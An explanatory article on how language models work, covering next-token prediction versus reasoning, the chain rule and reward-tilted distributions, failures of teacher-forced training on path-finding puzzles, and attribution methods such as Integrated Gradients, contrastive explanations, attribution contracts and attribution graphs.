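In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). o1-preview did better than the older models on many of these tests, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

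At first, the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. o1 scored 100% on forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% on forming them from the second, a much rarer task. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens of hidden reasoning on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, despite its similar accuracy on both.

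McCoy and colleagues' approach would lead one to expect roughly this result from a model with two kinds of training. Training on reasoning made the model better at algorithmic problems, and it was presumably also trained for a long time to predict text. The researchers couldn't say where the remaining sensitivity came from. It might arise while the model writes its chain of reasoning, or when it settles on one line of reasoning because the answer looks more plausible. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, because the company did not show users the chains.

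These figures describe an early reasoning model, and later ones may do much better at ciphers. But a related weakness was still visible in June 2026. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight leading models on two sets of probability problems. The models averaged 0.96 on standard exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Disguising a problem's usual wording reduced performance by more than 20%, and misleading hints reduced it by up to 34%.

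The effect of disguising a problem looks like the sensitivity to familiar text that McCoy and colleagues found. The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 is harder to interpret, because counterintuitive problems also fool people, and we don't attribute people's mistakes to learning by predicting tokens.

None of this limits what a model can produce. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, at the first attempt. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the cipher results that language models can only reproduce familiar text. Researchers still disagree about what such a model is doing when it "reasons".

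### Does the training task reveal the mechanism?

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a language model writes by predicting tokens, but they deny that this is all it does. Every token comes from arithmetic on lists of numbers, but they argue that a model is more than a number cruncher because training adjusted the arithmetic to make it good at predicting tokens, and this gave it a function. By the same reasoning, developers who then train it to answer questions or give advice have given it a new function.

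Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to Play-Doh, which its makers originally sold as wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and it became a toy when the company adapted it for them by adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was developed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the formula to suit them, so Grzankowski and colleagues say that it is still just a water displacer.

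On this view, a model that has had only the first phase of training is a next-token predictor, whatever people use it for, while a chat assistant is something more. This distinction affects what people should expect of the assistant and what standards they should hold it to, but it doesn't explain how the assistant works.

Their other argument compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why only the first can name pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. This is right, but it is an objection only to the short statement that a model predicts the next token. A defender could add that the two models learned to predict different text, and McCoy and colleagues include the training text in their account for this reason.

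A more ambitious analogy comes from biology. George Williams and later Richard Dawkins popularised the "gene's eye view", the idea that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics replied that genes have to work together in a genome, and that some genes spread copies of themselves while disrupting the genome they belong to. The philosopher David Hull proposed that evolution involves both replicators, such as genes, and interactors, which interact with their environment and so determine which replicators survive. An account of how genes pass from parent to offspring would leave out the interactors.

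Grzankowski and colleagues think that an account of how a model adds each token similarly leaves out the organisation that makes a paragraph coherent. They conclude that a model is also a "token network mapping" device, which has learned how tokens relate to one another across long stretches of text. The analogy makes a good case for looking for this organisation, but their evidence for it is weaker. They cite the amount of earlier text that attention can reach, and the concepts that researchers at the AI company Anthropic have found inside its models. A model could have access to earlier text without using it in an organised way, so showing that it does will take experiments inside models, which later sections cover.

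Scott Alexander makes a simpler argument in the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, that "it predicts the next token" confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult adding two numbers carries the one without feeling that they are predicting anything. Training by prediction might likewise have given a language model ordinary methods of arithmetic, or ones that no person would recognise.

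Predictive coding is a theory, and Alexander calls it a close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction. His main point doesn't depend on it, because the pair table and Llama share a training objective and have almost nothing else in common. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz also argue that knowing the objective reveals little about the mechanism. To learn which method a model uses, researchers have to look inside it, as researchers at Anthropic did when they studied how Claude counts towards a line break.

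The argument shows only that "there is nothing inside but prediction" doesn't follow from "training rewarded prediction". It doesn't show that models think or understand, and it doesn't conflict with the cipher results. McCoy and colleagues use evolution to explain back pain, while Alexander uses it to explain why arithmetic doesn't feel like reproduction, and both are right about evolution. A system's history can be useful for predicting where it will fail, even when it does little to explain how the system works.

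### How the first token can depend on the last

Generating text one token at a time doesn't in itself limit what a model can write, because any probability distribution over texts can be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities. People often worry that the method is short-sighted, since a person telling a joke knows the punchline before starting, while a model commits to only one token at a time.

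Suppose a language has only two tokens, *a* and *b*, and every text is two tokens long. Someone gives each text a weight: 1 for *aa*, 1 for *ab*, 7 for *ba* and 1 for *bb*. The weights add up to 10, so the texts have probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. A program that writes one token at a time can produce these texts in the same proportions if it uses the following probabilities.

| First token | Total weight of texts that start with it | Probability | Then *a* | Then *b* |
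|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 7 + 1 = 8 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The probability of *ba* is 0.8 × 0.875, or 0.7, as it should be. Only complete texts have weights, so the token *b* gets its probability of 0.8 from what can come after it.

The same procedure works for any probability distribution over texts of limited length. To find the probability of an opening, add up the probabilities of every text that begins with it. Then divide the probability of each opening by the probability of the same opening without its last token:

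$$\pi(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \frac{p(y_1, \dots, y_t)}{p(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Multiplying these fractions along a text cancels everything except the probability of the whole text, which is the chain rule again. So for any distribution over finite texts that a brilliant planner would produce, some set of next-token probabilities produces exactly the same distribution.

A first token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it, so the most probable first token may not begin the most probable text. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can therefore miss that text.

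Blondel and colleagues use the chain rule to connect autoregressive models with energy-based models, which give each complete text a score $R$ and make its probability proportional to $e^R$. In the example, the scores are the logarithms of the weights: 1.95 for *ba* and 0 for the others. Blondel and colleagues split each score into a part $r$ for every token, given the text before it, and show how to convert these parts into the logits $q$ of an autoregressive model. For every token except the last,

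$$q(\text{text so far}, y) = r(\text{text so far}, y) + V(\text{text so far} + y)$$

The term $V$ is the logarithm of the total weight of everything that could follow. Nothing follows the last token, so its logit is just its own score. In the example, the first token has no score of its own, so its logit equals $V$, which is log 2 (0.69) for *a* and log 8 (2.08) for *b*. Softmax turns these into 0.2 and 0.8. The conversion can also be reversed, and each set of scores $r$ corresponds to exactly one set of logits, which is why Blondel and colleagues call it a bijection.

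Converting logits into scores takes little computation, but converting scores into logits is infeasible for real text because $V$ is a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of only ten tokens.

A model trained on examples doesn't need to calculate the sum. If the four texts appear in the training data in the proportions 1:1:7:1, eight texts in every ten begin with *b*, and a model that matches this frequency will give *b* a probability of 0.8. Blondel and colleagues prove that the best possible next-token model and the best possible whole-text model, each trained on the same examples with the usual loss, define the same distribution. They checked this with tiny transformers, using vocabularies and texts small enough to calculate every sum exactly. Both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss.

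Blondel and colleagues describe this as an ability to look ahead. That description fits the probabilities but can mislead readers about the mechanism. A model might give *b* a probability of 0.8 because it has internally prepared the text *ba*, or because it has learned that texts usually start with *b*. The output is the same either way, so the theorem doesn't establish which has happened.

### What a model predicts after training on rewards

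In the first phase of training, a document always shows whether the model's prediction was right. Reinforcement learning has no such document. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) treats the text so far as a situation and each token in the vocabulary as a possible action. Rewards then change the model's distribution over complete responses.

Blondel and colleagues give the ideal result of this training. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference model, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a complete response and $R$ is its reward, then training with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference leads towards

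$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y')}}$$

Suppose that human raters like *ab*, one of the four short texts, and that its reward is about 2.2 while the others get 0. This multiplies its weight by 9, from 0.1 to 0.9, and raises the total of the weights from 1 to 1.8, so the probability of *ab* is now 0.5. The probability of *a* as the first token rises from 0.2 to 0.56 because of a reward that depends on the second token, since *aa* gets no reward.

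A probability of 0.56 for *a* is how often this model will write *a*, whereas only two in ten existing texts begin with *a*. People still call it a prediction because the calculation has the same form, with logits, softmax and one token at a time. Shanahan noted in 2022 that his point about what models really do holds even after training on human feedback. That is true of the form of the calculation, but the model's probabilities no longer estimate which words are likely to come next in the public's writing.

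The formula also suggests why such a model might keep some of its earlier behavior. Rewards multiply the reference model's probabilities, so a response that was very improbable before training starts at a disadvantage. If one response was a million times less probable than another, it would need an additional reward of about 14 to become equally probable. This may be part of the reason o1 still had more difficulty with improbable answers, though the details of its training are not public, and real training only approximates the formula.

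### What a model can express and what it learns

The chain rule guarantees that suitable next-token probabilities exist, but not that a transformer can compute them efficiently or that training will find them. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their main results hold for models that can represent any function, while a real model has to estimate the value of every possible continuation from the preceding tokens alone.

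A familiar objection to next-token prediction is that small errors build up. If the chance of a wrong token is 0.01 at each step, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 0.86. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) give this usual calculation in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, but they consider the problem the less serious one. It assumes that the model has learned good probabilities and makes mistakes only while writing, so a program that checked the text and went back could fix them. They are more concerned that training can fail to produce good probabilities at all.

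They demonstrate this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star, and each point has a number. One path might run 5, 12, 31, 70 and another 5, 8, 44, 19. The model sees a shuffled list of the links (44 to 19, 5 to 12, 5 to 8 and so on), along with the start, 5, and the goal, 19. It has to write the path between them, which here is 5, 8, 44, 19.

It is easy to solve by working backwards from 19. Only one link leads into 19, from 44, and only one leads into 44, from 8, so 8 is the right place to start.

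Ordinary training discourages the model from learning this, because the model always predicts from the correct earlier numbers. To predict 44, it only has to find the link that starts at 8, and to predict 19, the link that starts at 44. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Using the cheat, the model soon predicts every number correctly except the one after 5, because two links start at 5 and looking them up doesn't show which one to take.

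By then, the model already predicts the later numbers perfectly, so they no longer provide the feedback that could have taught it to trace the path backwards, one link at a time. It would have to learn the whole backward trace from a single signal, whether the first step was right. An almost correct procedure gets no credit, because one wrong link leads to an arbitrary place. If the path had ten steps and each step of the procedure had ten plausible versions, only one of ten billion combinations would work.

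Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two kinds of transformer, one of them already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a model with a different design. Each trained on 200,000 puzzles until it solved them all. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, which is right about 20% of the time when there are five paths.

Three further experiments support their account of what went wrong:

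- They gave trained models a randomly chosen first step, which was often wrong. The models almost always followed that path to its end, even when it didn't lead to the goal.
- They trained models to write the path backwards, starting from the goal. Each number then follows from the one before, and even models that started with no training learned the task.
- They hid the correct earlier numbers during training and replaced them with a meaningless token, so that the models couldn't cheat. Most of the puzzles then became too hard to learn. On some of the easier ones, though, the models could solve new examples, and they learned the later numbers first.

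Blondel and colleagues reply that the training objective is sound, since its true minimum gives the right probabilities, and that the difficulty is in reaching that minimum. The two positions are compatible because the theorem concerns the average loss over every puzzle that could come up, while Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had a low loss only on the puzzles they trained on, presumably because they had memorised the first steps. The existence of a better model with the same training objective is little help to someone who has to use one of these.

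It is unclear how far the result extends to large models trained on ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to write resolutions that follow from the backstory without learning to plan the backstory in advance, but they call this a conjecture. The puzzle also requires the model to answer immediately. If the model could write notes first, it could trace the path backwards and then copy it out in the right order.

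*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simple task on which a model does better when it writes out the steps. The model must say whether a long string of random bits contains an odd number of 1s. Some training examples give only the answer, and others work through the bits one at a time. Suppose that a model trained on both kinds is right half the time when it answers immediately and always right when it writes out the steps. If 10% of its responses include the steps at first, and each further round of training uses only its correct responses, that share rises to about 18%, then 31%, 47% and 64%. The model's responses become longer and more accurate, even though the training doesn't reward length itself. The proof, which covers a simplified model, requires that worked examples are not vanishingly rare in the original text.

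### What a perfect predictor would contain

The theorems so far concern a model's probabilities, while *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu et al., 2025) proves a result about its internal vectors. The paper assumes that hidden variables called concepts, such as topic or tense, generate the text, and that each has a limited number of possible values. It also assumes that the model has learned the correct next-token probabilities, and that the possible next tokens are varied enough to distinguish the concepts. Under these conditions, the vector from which the model computes its logits approximately encodes how probable each value of each concept is, given the text so far. The encoded values may be mixed together, but a single matrix multiplication could separate them.

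If real text and real models came close to these conditions, researchers would have a reason to expect that simple tools could find concepts inside a network. But perfect prediction is a demanding condition, as the path-finding puzzle shows. Liu and colleagues also describe the concepts as human-interpretable when they set up the problem, but their proof would work equally well for hidden variables that no person has a word for. It therefore can't rule out the alien concepts that worry Ayonrinde and Jaburi.

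## Tracing an answer back to the words in the prompt

Attribution methods score each word, token or sentence in a prompt by its influence on a model's output, without requiring a researcher to interpret the model's internal vectors. The scores can help a user find which part of a document led to a claim in a summary, but they depend on which output the researcher is explaining and which parts of the text can receive a score. Researchers have many more of these choices to make with a language model than with the classifiers for which they first designed the methods.

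### Removing words and measuring gradients

The most direct method is to remove a word and run the model again. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the logit of token $y$ after the text $x$, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the same text without word $i$, the word's score is

$$S_i = q(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x_{\neg i})$$

Suppose that "barking" has a logit of 6.0 after "Can you stop the dog from" and a logit of 3.5 when "dog" is removed. The score of "dog" is then 2.5. Scoring each word takes a separate run of the model, so a 2,000-word document takes 2,000 runs. Researchers also disagree about how to remove a word. Some replace it with a meaningless token, some use another model to fill in a plausible substitute, and some block the attention heads' access to it. If the altered text is unlike the model's training data, the logit may fall for that reason alone.

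Gradients take less computation, because one backward pass through the network gives them for every word. The gradient of a logit contains, for each number in a word's embedding, the rate at which the logit would change if that number changed very slightly. Multiplying each rate by the corresponding number and adding up the results gives a score for the word. The score estimates the effect of a large change from the effect of a tiny one, so it can be badly wrong when the logit rises steeply at first and then levels off.

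Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 to deal with this problem. The method starts from a baseline $x_0$, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero, and moves in a straight line to the real text $x$, averaging the gradient along the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the output, such as a logit, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a number of small steps. For a sufficiently smooth function, the scores have a property called completeness:

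$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x_0)$$

In other words, the scores add up to exactly the amount by which the output changed between the baseline and the real text.

Neither of the simpler methods guarantees this. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, to get an output of 6, and the baseline for both inputs is 0. Setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so the removal method gives each input a score of 6, for a total of 12. Multiplying gradients by inputs gives the same scores. Integrated Gradients gives each input 3, for a total of 6.

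Other divisions also satisfy completeness. A path that raised the first input to 2 before changing the second would give scores of 0 and 6, which also add up to 6. The straight path treats the inputs more evenly, but for a language model it passes through embeddings that don't belong to any real word.

### Why this token and not that one?

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has two possible outputs, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Each choice also determines features such as part of speech, tense and meaning. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all of these. When they asked why GPT-2 predicted "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from", the usual methods mostly pointed to "from". That word rules out "bark" and "barks", but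 it supports "crying" and "walking" just as well as "barking".

Their remedy is to explain the gap between the logit of the chosen token and the logit of an alternative, called the foil. With removal, a word's contrastive score is the amount by which the gap shrinks when the word is missing:

$$S_i^* = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

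Here $y_t$ is the chosen token and $y_f$ is the foil. The same subtraction works with gradients. The numbers in this table are invented but follow the pattern in Yin and Neubig's example.

| Word removed | Fall in logit of "barking" | Fall in logit of "crying" | Fall in logit of "walking" | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
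| dog | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| from | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The word "dog" explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking", since people usually want to stop something unpleasant.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". The contrastive methods generally ranked words like "teenagers" higher than the ordinary methods did, and the ordinary methods sometimes did no better than random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the important word was far from the predicted one. This is good evidence that the explanations match what a linguist would expect, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model could reach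 the right pronoun by relying on some other word.

They also ran a study with ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student saw sentences with the next word missing and guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. The students made 4,000 guesses in total. The sentences were balanced so that GPT-2 was right half the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
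|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Removal | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive removal | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions led to significantly more correct guesses than the ordinary ones, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when users most need a warning, even the best explanations left the students guessing barely better than chance. The study supports contrast as an improvement to attribution, but it gives little reason to think that coloured words alone let people predict a model's output.

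Contrastive scores may be more useful for finding patterns across many sentences. Yin and Neubig grouped foils by which input words distinguished them from a given target. When the target was "man", for example, one group was mostly inanimate nouns, such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". They also found that when GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, a name or pronoun of that same gender elsewhere in the text had often influenced the choice.

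### The model's own words as input

A contrast settles which alternative the explanation is about, but it leaves another difficulty, which is that a language model also reads its own earlier tokens. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores therefore have no fixed meaning until the researcher makes five choices:

- The score is the number to explain, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability.
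- The conditioning is whatever the researcher holds fixed. Fixed words stay in the text that the model reads, but the attribution method doesn't vary them.
- The output is the part of the response to explain, which could be one token or all of it.
- The process is the way the model generates text, such as one token at a time or by filling in masks.
- The eligible features are the parts of the text that can receive a score.

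Nguyen calls a full set of choices an attribution contract. The paper's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Each of three contracts replaces the vague question "Why did it write that?" with a different question.

| Question | Output | Eligible words | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which earlier words helped the model predict "noir"? | noir | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing |
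| Given what it had already written, which prompt words explain "noir"? | noir | The prompt | Le chien est |
| Which prompt words explain the translation? | Le chien est noir | The prompt | Le chien est noir |

Under the first contract, most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", because a French sentence that begins this way needs an adjective or something similar. Under the second, most goes to "black". The third adds up the log-probabilities of all four French words, so "dog" can receive a high score for making "chien" more likely. All three results are correct, and all come from applying Integrated Gradients to the same model and text.

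To measure how much this matters, Nguyen took 120 questions from a public dataset, Natural Questions Open, and had a model called OLMoE-1B-7B answer each in at most 16 tokens. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each token in the answers, with all the earlier text eligible. On average, the attribution divided as follows, ignoring whether a word raised or lowered the logit:

| Part of the text | Share of attribution |
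|---|---|
| Markers that separate the parts of the conversation | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

Much of the 36% went to the marker at the start of the text, which attracts a lot of attention in many models although it carries no content.

When a model answers "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", its own first word, "Charles", may get a higher score for "Darwin" than anything in the question, even though the model wrote "Charles" because of the question. The scores describe what helped at one step, given the words already written, so they can't show how much the question contributed to the whole answer. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from these scores that the question mattered less than the model's own words.

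The mistake could mislead a developer. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the attribution for that fact falls mostly on the words of the summary just before it. The developer might decide that the source document was harmless and change how the model chooses its tokens. To find out whether a misleading passage in the document was responsible, the developer would need to hold the summary fixed up to the invented fact and score only the document's words.

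Which prompt words looked important also depended on what was held fixed and what was being explained. When Nguyen held the earlier answer tokens fixed, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two top-five lists overlapped by 56%. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its logit changed the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.57. Unlike a logit, a log-probability also depends on the logits of the other candidate tokens.

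These figures come from short answers, one main model and one attribution method. The 29% would probably be different for a long essay, where the model has written most of the text before a typical token. Nguyen works at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, so has a professional interest in how people judge explanations. Nguyen says the paper's views don't necessarily reflect the company's. The central argument doesn't depend on the measurements, since anyone can check that the three questions about "noir" are different. Researchers using the framework still have to decide which question to ask.

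### When the scores don't add up

Nguyen also found that Integrated Gradients can lose its completeness property. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As the method moves from the baseline to the real text, the router may switch experts, which makes the logit jump in a way that gradients don't capture.

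Taking more steps normally shrinks the gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in the logit steadily. In a test on 60 questions, however, the median gap was 56% of the real change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real text, the gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200, so sudden switches between experts were the main cause of the gap. On Steerling-8B, which has no such router, the gap generally shrank as the number of steps grew.

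Yet the OLMoE scores were informative. For 91% of the answer tokens tested, removing tokens in order of their scores had more effect than removing them in random order. Beating a random order is a weak test, but the result shows that a method can fail its own mathematical guarantee and still identify words that matter. Meeting the guarantee doesn't ensure that a method is useful, either. Nguyen cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that complete methods of a certain kind, including Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at some practical tasks, such as finding out whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

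Diffusion language models need their own standards for tracing an answer, because they fill in text over several passes. If such a model fills in "Paris", a researcher might ask which words in the prompt led to it, or which pass ruled out other capitals. Answering the second question requires changing a pass instead of a word.

### Explaining a whole answer

Most users want an explanation of a paragraph or a conclusion, but methods that remove part of the prompt need a single number to compare before and after the removal. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to get this number. If the model's probabilities are available, a program can calculate the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer and measure how far it falls when part of the prompt is missing. If only the model's text is available,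 the program can generate a new answer from the altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original.

The method developed by Monteiro Paes and colleagues first scores whole sentences, then breaks only the most important ones into phrases or words. This keeps the number of model runs roughly proportional to the number of pieces, even for a long document. In one example, the method linked the word "motorway" in a summary to "M54", the name of a road, in the article. In tests on summaries and answers to questions, it generally identified more influential text than PartitionSHAP, an existing method. The margin was wide for one small summarising model and narrow elsewhere. In a survey, 88 practitioners judged explanations based on text similarity to be more faithful than those based on the model's probabilities. The automated tests had not shown this difference. The researchers acknowledge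 that the survey measured only how faithful the explanations seemed.

Removing one piece of the prompt at a time can underrate words that can be inferred from each other. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient." If "doctor" is missing, the model can infer it from "patient", and vice versa. Both words therefore get low scores, and the method might rank "his" as the most important word.

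Chang and colleagues instead look for the group of words whose removal makes the original answer least likely. There are over 75 million ways to choose five tokens from a prompt of 100, too many to try on a large model. Their program starts with the tokens that have the largest gradients, then repeatedly swaps one token in the group for one outside it. It keeps the swap if removing the new group lowers the probability of the answer further. This can find "doctor" and "patient" together, but the final group may not be the best one, and the researcher has to decide its size in advance.

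A method that measures only the prompt's direct influence on an answer could overlook sentences that influence it through a chain of reasoning. Suppose a prompt says, in three sentences, that Ann has 3 boxes, each box holds 4 pens, and she gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The last line directly uses the 12 and the sentence about giving pens away, so the method could miss the sentences about the boxes, which influence the answer through the 12.

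Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass influence back through the text that the model wrote. They use any ordinary attribution method to measure how much each piece of text directly affects each later piece. They discard negative scores and scale the rest so that the influences on each generated piece add up to 1. If $A_{t,i}$ is the direct influence of piece $i$ on piece $t$, the total influence of a prompt sentence $p$ is

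$$T_{t,p} = A_{t,p} + \sum_{g} A_{t,g}\, T_{g,p}$$

where the sum runs over the pieces $g$ that the model wrote before $t$. In the example, suppose that each sentence about the boxes has an influence of 0.5 on "3 × 4 = 12". Suppose also that this line has an influence of 0.6 on the last line, and the sentence about giving pens away has 0.4. Each sentence about the boxes then has a total influence of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, on the last line. Counting only direct influence would give them both 0.

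Walker and Ewetz tested this on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using four models and five attribution methods. They measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received close to an equal share of the attribution. The graph improved this figure by 40% on average and did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. In the largest relative improvement, the figure rose from 0.196 to 0.458, so more than half of the relevant sentences still received too much or too little attribution. The measure assumes that a model should use every relevant sentence about equally. In their other tests, which avoid this assumption, Walker and Ewetz removed highly scored sentences and checked whether the original answer became less likely. The graph did better in every comparison in these tests, but the average gains were smaller, at 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets.

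Discarding negative scores keeps the arithmetic stable, but it also hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. A user who asks why a model ignored a warning in the prompt would learn nothing about the warning from this graph.

All these methods require extra computation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) reduce it by using attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Averaging the weights over all the heads gives poor results for some models, so they learn how much to rely on each head by comparing its weights with the measured effects of removing text. This takes about 64,000 runs for each model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. The results were about as accurate as those of methods that need at least 32 runs for every answer.

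They also applied the method to the reasoning that a model writes before its final response, scoring how much each thought influenced the conclusion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish a source that influenced a statement from one that supports it. For example, a false sentence in a document may heavily influence a claim, while the true sentence that a reader needs to check the claim may have no influence.

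### One answer is one draw

The random choice of tokens affects the result when a researcher generates a new answer, but not when they keep the original answer fixed and measure its probability. Suppose a model recommends approving a loan in 55 out of 100 runs with the same prompt. A researcher removes the applicant's postcode, runs the model once and gets a refusal. This is hardly evidence about the postcode, because the original prompt would have produced a refusal 45% of the time. Even with 100 runs of each prompt, each count of approvals would typically be off by about five in either direction, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

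Resampling means generating many continuations from the same point and comparing the distributions of answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, and uses it repeatedly to measure how resilient individual sentences are. A single deletion from a chain of reasoning can be misleading. Suppose a researcher deletes "The patient may be allergic to penicillin". If the researcher keeps the rest of the reasoning, the later sentences may still reflect the allergy. If the researcher instead lets the model continue freely from that point, it may write the same thought again two lines later, so the deletion seems to have no effect even though the thought could be essential to the conclusion.

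Resampling shows how a change affects the range of possible answers, but someone investigating a particular incident may want to know what the model would have done on that occasion. Two research groups have proposed answering this by treating chance as part of the calculation. A program can sample a token by adding a random number to every logit and choosing the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \,(q_v + U_v)$$

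If the random numbers $U_v$ come from the Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose the logits of "all", "the" and "your" are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4. The totals are 1.4, 1.9 and 0.5, so the program writes "the". If a different prompt had raised the logit of "all" to 1.8, its total would have been 2.0, and the same random numbers would have produced "all". When nobody recorded the random numbers, researchers can infer which values are consistent with the token that came out.

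*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can go wrong for agents, which are language models that take actions. In one example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle instead. The random numbers that favoured the token "2" with the bear also favour it with the lion, but option 2 is now to face the lion. The calculation therefore uses a cautious choice as evidence that the agent would have been reckless.

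Pona and colleagues suggest reasoning about what the action means. They would first classify hiding as cautious, then raise the probability of the cautious options in the new scene. In one test, they altered the internal activity of a small model, GPT-2 XL, to make its biographies of men resemble biographies of women, and asked how 250 biographies would have turned out. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and in 4% with theirs.

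The low figure is partly a result of the design, since the method uses the observed profession to calculate the new biography. Whether the profession should be kept depends on the question. If making a biography female leads GPT-2 XL to change a surgeon into a nurse, a researcher looking for bias needs to see that change, and this method could hide it. The lion example is more persuasive because the number "2" has no meaning that carries over from one scene to the other.

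### Influence without a mechanism

Even a perfectly accurate attribution doesn't show how the model used the words it identifies. For example, a program that looks up sums in a stored list and one that adds the digits and carries could get the same attribution scores.

Walker and Ewetz describe their graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. Its arrows connect pieces of text, so an arrow from "3 × 4 = 12" to "12 − 2 = 10" doesn't show which attention heads or layers were involved. The graph would also leave out any calculation the model did without writing it down. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also say that their explanations don't fully describe how a model makes predictions, and they warn that someone could steer an explanation algorithm to conceal a model's bad behaviour.

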